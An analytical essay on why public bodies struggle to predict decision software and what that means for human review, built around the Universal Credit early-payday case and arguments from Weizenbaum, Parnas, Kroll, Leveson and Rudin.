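# Why operators cannot reliably predict complex decision software, and what this means for oversight of automated public decisions

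## Decision software, the people who run it and the officials who review it

Decision software is software that makes, calculates or recommends a decision about a person's case. A program that routes letters to the right desk falls outside the definition, because it does not determine anyone's rights. Public bodies use decision software to work out benefits and taxes, grant licences and sort people by risk. Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024).

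*The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) defines automated decision-making to include software that leaves the final decision to a person. Under this definition, a program qualifies if it offers an official several options, recommends one outcome, carries out a decision unless someone stops it, or handles the whole decision alone. The paper does not use human involvement as the dividing line, because an official who only works through a checklist decides much as a computer would.

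Such software comes in three kinds, which reach their outputs differently.

In software based on written rules, a programmer turns legal provisions into instructions, and the computer applies them to the facts of a case. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, works this way. The program starts from a maximum award, subtracts a share of the claimant's earnings and pays the rest. The same facts always give the same sum, which a patient person with the rules could calculate by hand.

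Developers build a statistical score from past cases whose outcomes they know. A fitting procedure weights each recorded feature so that the scores match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the software then applies the weights to new people. RentSense, a British system, analyses the payment patterns of social housing tenants to predict which are unlikely to pay their rent. No statute sets the weights. A high score means that tenants with similar records tended to fall behind, but the tenant being scored may not.

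A language model is a statistical model trained on a very large amount of text. It builds an answer one fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment according to how likely it is to follow the text so far. This choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get two different answers. The operator steers the model largely with instructions in ordinary language. The British government has trialled GOV.UK Chat, which uses OpenAI's technology to find content and answer questions on the government website. GOV.UK Chat does not decide cases, so it is a borderline example of decision software, but a wrong answer about a deadline could still cause someone to lose a benefit.

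### The people around the software

Six parties are involved in a typical system. The legislator passes the act, and a policy team in the ministry fills in the detail through regulations and scheme design. A programmer, who may work for an outside vendor, writes the code. The operator is the public body, including its staff, that runs the software and is accountable for its results. The reviewing official is meant to check, approve or overturn individual decisions. The person affected supplies some of the facts and is subject to the decision.

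Each person involved normally sees only part of the system. Legislators vote on a text that may say very little about the calculation. The act behind Universal Credit, for example, sets out the basic elements and leaves regulations to define each one. The policy team knows what the rule is for but seldom reads the code, and the programmer who knows the code may not know how a school or a hospital runs its payroll. A reviewing official sees one case on a screen, and the claimant sees only a bank statement. Outsiders see even less. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards point out that commercial secrecy can keep code from the public, and that programmers sometimes cannot explain how a particular decision was reached.

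### What "predict" can mean, and what oversight requires

An operator who says they can predict a system may mean that they can foresee its output for one person's facts (case prediction), which kinds of case it will get wrong (weak-spot prediction), or what share of all its decisions will be wrong (rate prediction).

People can easily have one of these abilities and lack another. An office that checks a sample every year may know that about two awards in a hundred are wrong, but not which ones. A clerk may be able to work out any award by hand but never notice that the rule treats one group of claimants badly.

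Oversight also takes several forms, and each leans on a different ability.

When a system has a "human in the loop", often no decision takes effect until an official approves it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to show that this phrase can cover very different degrees of involvement. They model the software as a machine that can put questions to a person, and they count a question as real only if the answer can change the output. If the person can only let the result through or stop it, they call the arrangement "trivial monitoring", because the content of the result does not depend on the person. If the machine asks one real question at the very end and the answer becomes the result, they call it "endpoint action". For example, a driver who can only accept or reject a route planner's single proposal is monitoring trivially,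 while a driver who chooses among several routes is taking an endpoint action. A benefits officer who can confirm or block a calculated award, but not change it, is also monitoring trivially. Chiodo and colleagues favour asking many real questions along the way, arguing that each one reveals something about what the machine is doing. Their argument rests on the structure of the set-up, not on measurements of how officials perform. They add that a series of pointless questions may breach the legal principle that a person's involvement must be meaningful.

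The approving official needs a view of the right outcome in the case at hand. This is close to case prediction, but one of the main disputes is whether the official must foresee what the software will do or only judge what it has done. Legal duties of human review, such as those in European data protection law, mostly concern this form of review.

Monitoring with power to intervene, also called having a human on the loop, lets decisions take effect automatically while an official watches and steps in when something looks wrong. The official can't read every decision when there are thousands, so they need weak-spot prediction to know where to look.

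In a review of aggregate results, managers, auditors or courts examine totals, samples and complaints after decisions have been made, then correct the system or withdraw it. They do not need to predict any single output. They do need rate prediction, because an observed error rate means little without an expected rate to compare it with. They also need figures broken down by group, since a good average can hide poor results for a small group. This check on the system as a whole is institutional oversight, as distinct from case review, which is the approval of a single decision.

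Each of these forms needs more than knowledge to work. Chiodo and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from earlier research: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on a judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. The power to intervene was missing in the best documented British case.

### Universal Credit and the two paydays

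In the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), four working mothers challenged the way in which the Department for Work and Pensions, the operator of Universal Credit, counted their wages. The rule was short. Universal Credit looks at a claimant's income over an assessment period of one month, which starts on the date of the claim and repeats from then on. The program counts the earnings actually received in that period, using data that employers send to the tax authority each time they pay their staff. Parents and people with limited capability for work may keep a fixed sum, the work allowance, before their earnings begin to reduce the benefit. For a claimant with an allowance the calculation is:

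award = maximum amount − 63% × (earnings in the period − work allowance)

If earnings fall below the allowance, the program deducts nothing.

Danielle Johnson worked as a dinner lady at a school, which paid her £472 a month on the last working day. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. Her maximum award was about £950 and her work allowance £192. When the last day of a month fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, her wages came early and landed in the previous period. The judgment sets out the calendar for 2018. Applying the formula to Johnson's rounded figures gives these awards for six of the year's periods:

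| Assessment period, 2018 | Paydays in the period | Earnings counted | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January – 27 February | 31 January | £472 | £774 |
| 28 February – 30 March | 28 February, 29 March | £944 | £476 |
| 31 March – 29 April | none | £0 | £950 |
| 30 April – 30 May | 30 April | £472 | £774 |
| 31 May – 29 June | 31 May, 29 June | £944 | £476 |
| 30 June – 30 July | none | £0 | £950 |

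These sums are close to the awards in Johnson's evidence: about £750 with one salary, about £480 with two and over £900 with none. Her job, hours and pay had not changed. In March 2018 the 30th was Good Friday and the 31st a Saturday, so the school paid her on the 29th, and the program treated her income of £472 a month as if it had doubled.

The swings did not cancel out. Only one work allowance applies per period, however many salaries fall into it, and in a period without wages the allowance goes unused. Two ordinary periods would have brought Johnson £1,547, but a period with two salaries followed by one with none brought £1,426. The £121 difference is 63% of the unused £192 allowance. It arose four times in 2018, costing Johnson about £484 over the year. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the yearly loss at £1,168, based on the higher allowance of April 2020. That figure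 is the unused allowance, and the benefit lost is 63% of it, about £736.

The timing of payments made matters worse. The department pays within seven days of the end of an assessment period, so the £476 for March would have arrived in early April, with no wages due until the 30th. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, was awarded £64.91 after a period with two salaries and £1,281.19 after a period with none. She later took less skilled work with employers whose paydays did not clash with her assessment periods. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent.

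Case prediction was not difficult here. Anyone with the formula, a payslip and a calendar could have worked out Johnson's awards years ahead, and the Court of Appeal remarked that even the date of Easter is known decades in advance. The record shows no weak-spot prediction, however. Officials held design workshops in November 2011 and January 2012, but the court found no evidence in the papers that anyone had raised the problem of early salaries with the minister. Officials had told him that the computer might be able to pick out large jumps in earnings for investigation, but the scheme never included that feature. One departmental witness believed that pay could not move between periods as long as employers reported the contractual payday. The tax authority's guidance told employers to report that date even when they paid early. Following it would have protected many claimants, though perhaps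 not those whose contracts set payday as the last working day. The benefit program's behaviour therefore depended on the dates that payroll clerks across the country entered, under guidance from a different department.

Case review would not have caught the fault either. Jobcentre staff did not warn the claimants that the date of a claim could matter. The regulations let an official depart from the earnings data if the data were wrong or late, but these data were correct and on time. An official who checked Johnson's award against the rules would have found it correct, and an auditor who checked a sample of awards the same way would also have missed the fault.

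The department defended the result as a consequence of automation. It said that the program needed simple inputs, and that judging which month each payment belonged to would require manual work on a vast scale. One witness put the minimum cost of a new calculator at about £7.35 million, while another said that a rebuild allowing periods to move would cost many hundreds of millions. The Court of Appeal agreed with the department about the meaning of the regulation. It rejected a lower court's view that the regulation allowed adjustments, because that reading would have opened up every irregular payment to argument. However, the department lost on a different ground when the court held on 22 June 2020 that the department's refusal to make an exception for this one problem was irrational, which in English law means that no reasonable minister could have struck the balance in that way. The judges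 accepted that a large scheme needs firm rules and will produce hard cases, but said that this problem was common, entirely predictable, harmful and at odds with the benefit's purpose of making work pay. Lady Justice Rose could not accept that nobody could modify the program to recognise a payday that coincides with the end of a period.

New regulations took effect on 16 November 2020 and let the department move a monthly salary into a neighbouring period. According to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020), officials expected that staff would at first make the corrections by hand after an alert. When asked whether the issue had come to light during the scheme's design, the officials could offer little background.

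Even the number of people affected remained uncertain. The court mentioned a possible figure of 85,000 claimants but called the statistics inconclusive. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) gives a figure of less than 1% of working claimants. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the department expected about 6.5 million households on the benefit at full scale, half of them in work, and 1% of the working households would be about 33,000. On either figure, the problem would barely have shown up in an overall error rate, although it affected the same households several times a year.

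The change did not apply to earlier months, and claimants continued to litigate over them. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), a hospital records assistant had received nothing for four periods in 2020. The first tribunal knew of the Johnson ruling but upheld the nil awards because they followed the regulations in force at the time. The Upper Tribunal set the awards aside in February 2023, three years after her claim.

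### How widely governments use decision software

There is no common count of these systems across countries. In Britain, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite a public register that lists at least 55 government systems, including a tool that helps determine which prison a person goes to. In Australia, the Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in fields from migration to veterans' entitlements. The department says most federal systems are relatively simple sets of rules, such as a program that calculates a rate of payment. Much of the software in use is therefore rule-based, like Universal Credit. New projects are moving towards statistical models and language models, whose outputs nobody can work out from simple facts such as pay and dates.

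The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2026, its prime minister set a target of moving half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). Agentic AI is software, usually built on a language model, that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The government's statement, the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government promises to introduce the software in phases and to assess its performance and impact continuously. It will also appraise ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new standards.

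A month later the cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with training for 80,000 federal employees (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Each ministry is to form a team under its minister, set targets and choose indicators for the change. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one. The Universal Credit case, which involved nothing more advanced than subtraction, supports their point about scale. The Emirati indicators amount to a review of aggregate results. Neither announcement contains a rule on who would review a decision about an individual or what the reviewer could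 change.

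## Why large software surprises its operators: two explanations

The rule behind Universal Credit was short enough to work out by hand, yet its results surprised the department. Most decision software is far longer, and writers on computing have offered two explanations for why its operators so often fail to foresee what it will do. One is that people cannot foresee how large programs will behave, however careful the makers are. The other is that a surprise shows someone made bad choices about how to specify, build and check the program.

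Which explanation is correct matters to public bodies. If size alone makes software unpredictable, oversight has to work without prediction, and a minister who failed to foresee a fault has a fair excuse. If the cause is instead the choices people made about the software, a court or a parliament can insist that a public body understand how it behaves.

### Programs that outlive the people who wrote them

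Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early advocate of the first explanation. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) discusses the large programs on which governments and armies relied, such as the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had built these systems over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of its programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no person or small group could explain its inner workings. Decisions then rest on criteria that nobody can state. Nobody can safely change the criteria either, because a substantial change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it.

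Weizenbaum returned to the argument in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). An essay in the online magazine Eurozine quotes the chapter at length and traces the idea back to 1967. That year Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, pointed out that a programming language forces people to be precise only about spelling and punctuation. They may still have a vague idea of what the finished program will do, and once several people write parts of it, no single programmer's intentions govern it. Longer programs are also harder to understand. In 1987 Weizenbaum gave the example of Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, which he thought nobody could properly comprehend. By the essay's figures, the Firefox browser has about a thousand times as many.

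The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a more modest claim, which Weizenbaum quoted, in 1960 that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but their criticism may come too late to matter. This fits public administration well. The Court of Appeal, for example, ruled on Universal Credit's early paydays more than eight years after the design workshops.

Weizenbaum starts from the premise that understanding a large program depends on knowledge its makers carry in their heads. The makers leave, and their successors add to the program without that knowledge. Meanwhile, the office comes to depend on the program. He concludes that the office can no longer predict the program, change it safely, or give it up.

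The first premise is the weak one, because makers can write down what they know. Weizenbaum himself exempted programs that rest on an explicit theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Coding errors aside, a user who doubts one of Mathlab's answers is doubting the mathematics, and can look it up. Benefit software should resemble Mathlab, since it implements a statute. Danielle Johnson's awards were easy to compare with the statute, and they matched it. Lost knowledge therefore does not explain what went wrong with Universal Credit, although it may explain why the department later found the program so expensive to change.

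### Jumps, combinations and chain reactions

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In the essays he submitted with his resignation, Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that even the most competent programmers cannot avoid surprises. His argument does not depend on anyone leaving or forgetting:

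1. Engineers can rule out surprises in a thing they build if small changes in what goes in always make small changes in what comes out, if it has few enough states to try them all, or if it consists of many copies of a small part that they can test fully.
2. Large programs have none of these features.
3. Therefore nobody can fully foresee what a large program will do, and better technology will not remove the difficulty.

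The first feature is continuity. A beam that bends a little under one tonne bends a little more under two, and an engineer can be confident about the loads in between. A program's output can change sharply after a small change in its input. The school paid Johnson's March wages on 29 March 2018, and her award for the period ending on the 30th was £476. If it had paid her on the 31st, the award would have been about £774. Any payday up to the 30th gives the lower figure, so the whole difference of £298 comes from moving payday from the 30th to the 31st.

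The number of possible states doubles with each yes-or-no fact a rule depends on, so a rule with 20 such facts has about a million states and one with 40 has about a trillion. Computer chips also have an enormous number of states, but manufacturers make them largely by repeating small circuits, so they can analyse one circuit and trust the copies. This method helps less with software, because programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same code repeatedly.

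Parnas thought that good practice helps. If programmers divide a program into modules, each module deals with few cases and one person can understand it completely. The surprises then come from combinations of modules. Ten modules form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Parnas also looked at mathematical logic, which can describe jumps, but found that the resulting expressions were often harder to read than the program. The discussion of testing covers how far formal proof has come since then.

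Parnas's conclusion about missile defence also depended on premises that do not apply to public offices. Nobody could have tested the shield under realistic conditions, and a nuclear war would have left no time to correct it. Benefit software runs every month for years, and staff can repair it. Parnas explained that ordinary software becomes reliable through this kind of use and repair. Managers release it once the rate of newly found errors has dropped to a level they accept, and users, or claimants in a benefits system, then encounter the remaining errors.

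The argument also does not apply equally to all decision software. In a simple statistical score that adds up weighted features, a slightly larger debt gives a slightly higher score. But if the operator sends a letter to everyone above a threshold, a slightly larger debt can again decide whether someone gets one.

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a similar view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that in some systems, despite backups and alarms, two or more small failures can combine in ways that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training do not cover. This property, which he called interactive complexity, mystifies operators because each alarm makes sense only to someone who already knows about the combination. A second property, tight coupling, means that the steps follow one another with so little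 slack that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow concluded that accidents in systems with both properties are "normal", meaning that they follow from the system's structure, even if they seldom happen.

Universal Credit was tightly coupled, because payroll dates fed straight into awards with no step for a person to check strange results. The interaction fits this explanation less neatly, because the closest thing to a component failure was that employers reported the actual payday instead of the contractual one, which did no harm until it was combined with fixed assessment periods.

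Perrow's claim is difficult to test because it allows that accidents may be rare, so a long run without one does not contradict it. Other researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run complex and tightly coupled operations with few accidents. Perrow himself acknowledged that most systems avoid interactive complexity. He also described how better organisation and equipment had reduced both complexity and tight coupling in air traffic control, which means that complexity is at least partly a matter of design.

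### Somebody decided that the system was fit for use

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll bases his argument on design. He calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error, because it attributes to a machine what belongs to the people who built and deployed it. Those people had a purpose, and at some point somebody judged that the system served it. Outsiders can ask for the reasons behind that judgement, whether good or bad.

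Kroll describes two ways to understand software without tracing individual decisions through the code. Reviewers can study its design by asking what the software is for, who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets the requirements. They can also measure it by comparing its inputs with its outputs and following what happens to the people it affects. For example, advertising companies can rarely say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but they know how much money the system earns, and they spend heavily to keep it running.

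His argument has this form:

1. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for some purpose.
2. A responsible judgement of fitness needs evidence, and designers can build systems in such a way that the evidence exists.
3. An operator without such evidence has therefore chosen to run the system without it.
4. So if nobody can say what a system does, the fault lies with the people in charge of it. Kroll's word for this is "malpractice".

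He thinks complexity is no defence, because aviation software is very complex and still comes with strong guarantees. Its designers start from invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times. For example, if a pilot's control must always move the corresponding part of the wing, the designers conclude that they need several motors in case one fails. Eurozine's essay describes a related precaution, in which separate teams write different software for the same critical function. When three versions run side by side, two that agree can override the third. These precautions work even if nobody understands all the software on board.

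The same method would have suited Universal Credit. An invariant for a monthly benefit might be that a claimant whose job, hours, pay and household stay the same receives the same award every month. A designer who had written that down and checked the benefit rule against a calendar would have found the early paydays in an afternoon. Kroll describes how such problems get missed. A team that improves an early prototype step by step tends to deal with the most obvious requirements first, leaving little time for those that affect few users, as the early paydays did.

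The argument's second premise is weaker. A system that evidence shows to be fit in general can still surprise its operators in a particular case, and Kroll accepts that perfect foresight is too much to ask. He also says that a mistake is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided the bad outcome, and that the question of what counts as responsible enough is almost unexplored. Until it is answered, critics can easily allege malpractice after a bad outcome, but operators will struggle to tell beforehand what conduct would qualify.

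### Code that does exactly what it should not

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, traces nearly all serious accidents involving software to flaws in the requirements for what the software should do, rather than to programming mistakes. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent. The legs were working properly and engineers expected the signal, but the software requirements did not mention it and defined a signal from the legs as touchdown. The program therefore switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

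Software does not wear out, so it does not fail the way a bearing does. When it causes harm, it is carrying out its code. If the code also matches the requirements, only changing the requirements will help. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) condenses Leveson's book into seven lessons, the first of which is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The Universal Credit program was highly reliable in that its code worked as designed, as did the code that produced faulty results in Australian welfare administration.

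Leveson's remedy starts from the model that a controller, human or automatic, has of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when the model does not match the process. In effect, the Universal Credit program modeled a month's income as the money received within that month. Dobbe applies the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities who used a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that a proper model of that process would have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health. The designers could then have ruled out penalties that families had no way to dispute.

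Leveson's evidence comes mostly from spacecraft, aircraft and similar systems, whose makers spend heavily on removing programming errors, so the errors that remain will naturally be in the requirements. Benefit offices with smaller budgets may have more programming errors. Her finding also supports the first explanation more than it may seem to, because a flawed requirement is a human error that people may be unable to see in time. Parnas observed that designers often cannot settle the requirements until they have a working system to try out, unless they have built a similar one before.

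### Models that a person can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, asks more of the designers of statistical scores than Kroll does. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should be able to read the model itself, at least where decisions have serious consequences, whereas Kroll accepts evidence about a model that nobody can read.

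Rudin's best-known example is about predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use, does this with a formula that its owner keeps secret. Rudin and her co-workers instead used a program to find a short list of rules. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

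Rudin argues that this result is typical of data arranged in meaningful columns, such as age, income and missed payments. With such data, she says, readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones after careful work. She also argues that any explanation attached to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that was right in every case would be the model itself. She therefore concludes that public bodies should not use an opaque model for such decisions when a readable one performs as well.

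The first premise does not extend so easily to photographs, speech or free text. Even with orderly data, people sometimes give up readability for a small gain in accuracy. In the Eurozine essay, Chris Volinsky, whose team worked on the Netflix Prize, a contest for better film recommendations, says that the final solution combined more than 800 models and that nobody could comprehend it fully. Weizenbaum's followers could cite this as a program beyond understanding, but Rudin's could answer that the team was free to stop at a handful of models and accept slightly worse predictions.

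A readable rule can still be a bad one, as the one-line Universal Credit formula shows. The discussion of operators' predictions covers experiments that test whether people predict readable models better than opaque ones.

### How to prove that an office followed its own rule

Public bodies sometimes have a reason to keep a rule secret even if people could understand it. Tax inspectors do not publish how they choose returns for audit, because cheats would adapt. The people affected then cannot tell whether the office applied the same rule to everyone or made up a reason afterwards. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a solution from cryptography, the mathematics of secret and tamper-proof messages.

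Suppose a housing office gives tenants two points for each late payment in the past year and one for each week of arrears, and sends a warning at ten points. A tenant with three late payments and five weeks of arrears has eleven points, so she gets a warning. She does not know the rule and suspects the office invented it for her.

1. Before scoring anyone, the office writes the rule as a program and adds a long random number. It puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work back from the string to the rule. The office, for its part, cannot find a different rule that produces the same string. Cryptographers call the string a commitment, and it serves as a sealed envelope with a date on it.
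2. The office applies the rule to the tenant's record and tells her the result.
3. Along with the result, it sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is: "The sealed envelope contains a rule, and that rule, applied to this record, gives a warning." To produce the proof, the office's software translates the statement into a long list of simple equations and shows that the office holds numbers that solve them all, without disclosing the secret ones.
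4. The tenant, an adviser or a court runs a public checking program on the commitment, the record, the result and the proof. Had the office used any other rule, it would have had practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.
5. If the tenant goes to court, the judge can order the office to open the envelope in private. The office hands over the rule and the random number, and the judge's expert recomputes the string and compares it with the published one.

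Some decisions involve chance, as in the American lottery for immigrant visas. An office could cheat by drawing again until it liked the outcome. To prevent this, the office commits to a secret number beforehand and later combines that number with a public random number it could not have known in advance.

A tenant who checks the proof learns that the office fixed the rule before her case came up and that her result follows from it. If all tenants check against the same commitment, they also know that the same rule applied to all of them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues call this procedural regularity. The office can also prove selected facts about the rule, such as that it doesn't use a tenant's nationality. Even then, the rule can still disadvantage foreigners through a related feature such as address.

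The proof protects people against an office that changes or bends its rules, but not against one that does not understand them. It does not show that the rule is lawful or sensible, or that the record is correct. If a clerk has entered a late payment by mistake, the office can still prove that the wrong record leads to a warning. All of Danielle Johnson's awards would have passed. The proof also does not make the software more predictable, since it concerns a decision already made.

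### Where the two explanations disagree

The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Parnas accepts that good design removes many errors and that specifications can be wrong. Kroll accepts that there are mathematical limits to what analysing a program can reveal, and that no audit is guaranteed to uncover how a system works.

Weizenbaum and Parnas also have a different kind of prediction in mind from Kroll. They deny that anyone can list in advance all the cases in which a large program will go wrong, which is weak-spot prediction. Kroll asks the operator for a few firm guarantees and for evidence that the system mostly does its job, which is close to rate prediction. A public body can have both and still not know where the next fault will appear.

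They also agree about systems without such evidence. Parnas said nobody should trust the missile shield, and he left the project. Kroll would call it malpractice to put such a system into service. Weizenbaum wrote that responsibility had evaporated in the Pentagon's systems, but he meant this as an accusation. He told computer scientists that they could and must decide what to build.

The two explanations differ mainly on what happens as an operator takes more care. On the first, serious surprises become fewer and then level off well above zero, because the remaining ones come from combinations that no one thinks of. On the second, they keep falling until the public could reasonably accept what is left. Neither Parnas nor Kroll measures this, but Parnas does report how long one careful project took. In 1977 two American naval laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing program by the best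 academic methods, as a demonstration. They expected it to take two to four years, but eight years later the work was still going on. By contrast, someone with a calendar could have found the payday fault in a few hours.

How predictable software is also depends on who is trying to predict it. Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that a system's incomprehensibility depends on who is judging it and for what purpose, and is not a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerk who uses it every day but very hard to follow for the analyst who has to modify it.

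A well-funded team could predict a great deal about almost any benefit program if it had the code, the design documents, the case data and a year to study them. The operator usually has much less. A small council that licenses a risk score from a vendor may have only a screen, a manual and a support number. Kroll traces opacity to the power that a system's controllers have over the people it affects, but here the council is itself on the weaker side, because the vendor holds the design. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards expect this to get worse as governments move to language models that private companies design and run in ways unknown to outsiders.

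Kroll's argument still applies to the council as an institution, because the council signed the contract and could have asked for the evidence or bought something else. It does not apply to the official at the desk, who had no part in the purchase and cannot read the design. Weizenbaum's description is accurate for that official, regardless of what a better-equipped team could find out.

### Systems built up over decades

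Old systems best support the first explanation. Lehman (1980), a study of how programs change over their lifetime, notes that manufacturers improve a machine by designing a new model, whereas programmers usually add to the code they have. The existing structure wasn't designed for these new functions, and the documentation falls out of date. The Eurozine essay gives the example of Scotland's largest telescope, which is more than fifty years old. Its operation depends largely on one retired computer scientist, who has pieced together its successive layers of technology in his spare time.

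Kroll concedes part of this, writing that poorly documented development is remarkably common and that people who need design information for a review generally cannot get it. For such systems, his first route to understanding is mostly unavailable, which leaves only measurement. An office can feed invented cases into an old program and compare the results with the law, even if nobody can explain the code. This allows rate prediction, and weak-spot prediction for the kinds of case that somebody thought to invent. Kroll would add that letting the documents lapse was also a choice. That is a fair criticism of the ministry over thirty years, but less fair to the managers who inherited the program last spring.

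The first camp also has to allow for experience, since Parnas held that designers do well when they have built similar systems before. Tax and pension offices have done the same calculations for generations, and their staff know many of the odd cases, so these offices start with an advantage that the designers of the missile shield lacked. An office loses that advantage if it discards its staff's knowledge when it replaces its old program.

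### Language models

These arguments predate today's language models but also apply to them. In 1972 Weizenbaum distinguished programs that rest on a theory from programs whose builders care only about performance. He compared the second kind to a machine that rides a bicycle by shifting its weight whenever it tips, with no understanding of why this works. Language models are of the second kind, because their developers can say how they trained a model but have no theory from which they could derive its answer to a given question.

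Parnas distrusted the artificial intelligence of his day for a related reason. Its builders added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not handle, and ended up with programs that were poorly understood and hard to predict. An operator who adds a sentence to a language model's instructions after each bad answer works in much the same way.

Kroll grants that it is generally hard to understand how machine-learned models work, and that methods for testing their internals were far from settled in 2018. He blames operators who use machine learning without asking what the resulting model should capture. This criticism applies more strongly to language models, because the developer trained the model for general use and never judged it fit to assess a disability claim. If anyone has made that judgement, it is the public body, which knows less than the developer about how the model works.

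He also insists that any computer system can be made reproducible, even one that uses chance, because engineers can store the random numbers. A public body that runs its own copy of a language model can do this with some effort, but one that rents access from a company depends on the company to keep the old version available. Reproducing an answer shows what happened in a past case, but it does not let the official predict how the model will respond when the next claimant describes the same circumstances in different words.

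Rudin's argument does not offer a readable substitute for a model that has to interpret a claimant's letter, but it does apply to the decision that follows. Once the income, the dates and the number of children have been extracted from the letter into meaningful columns, a written rule or a short table of points can make the decision. An operator who uses the language model only to extract these facts can still be surprised by its output, but the reviewing official can check the few extracted facts against the letter.

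## The case that an official can review a decision without predicting the software

An official can check extracted facts against a claimant's letter without knowing how the language model found them. The same may be true of a whole decision. On this view, a reviewing official needs the evidence, the legal standard and the power to replace the result, and can leave it to others to understand how the software works.

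Bodies that hear appeals against human officials already review decisions they could not have predicted. They look at the claimant's circumstances, apply the law and reach their own result, without studying how the first official thinks. Australian lawyers call this merits review. In *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979), the Federal Court of Australia held that a tribunal must ask whether the decision was the correct or preferable one on the material before the tribunal. That material may include evidence the first official never saw.

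The argument is that a claimant's entitlement depends on her circumstances and the law, not on what produced the first decision. A reviewer who can establish the circumstances and the law can therefore work out the right result herself. If the software's result differs, it is wrong, however the software reached it. The reviewer does not need to predict the software's output, because she compares two results that already exist. The method also works when nobody can explain the software or when a vendor replaces its model overnight.

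The comparison with a human official has limits. A program repeats its mistake in every similar file, while an appeal helps only the person who brings it. The program may also make the same mistake again a month later in a file that has been corrected. The reviewer must also apply the same law as the software, as the first tribunal did when it upheld the decisions to award the hospital records assistant no Universal Credit.

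How far a reviewer can decide a case afresh also depends on what the software decided. A reviewer has to do different things to reassess a person's income, the hours of home care she needs, and her risk of falling behind with the rent.

### Income and other facts that someone can check

A payslip or a bank statement settles most disputes about income. The reviewer needs the document, time to read it and the power to correct the record. All she needs to know about the software is where to enter the correction so that the program does not restore the error.

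The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an Australian case in which staff had the relevant document but did not look at it. The Department of Home Affairs had refused a protection visa to a man the report calls Mr D. One division of a tribunal set the refusal aside and sent his application back to the department. Another division, which was dealing with his wife's application, then ruled that it had no jurisdiction over his because the first division had already decided it. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason. In October 2023 that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his bridging visa, which had let him stay and work while he waited.

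Mr D's employer suspended him, and his family had no income for over two months. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told him to apply for a new bridging visa, then rejected one application because he supposedly had no valid case pending, and another because nobody had revoked the cancellation. His third application succeeded. When he complained, the department had told him that nobody could review a decision once it was made. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful and noted that the department had all the information it needed to see this. The department accepted all six recommendations, including a review of its safeguards for automated decisions.

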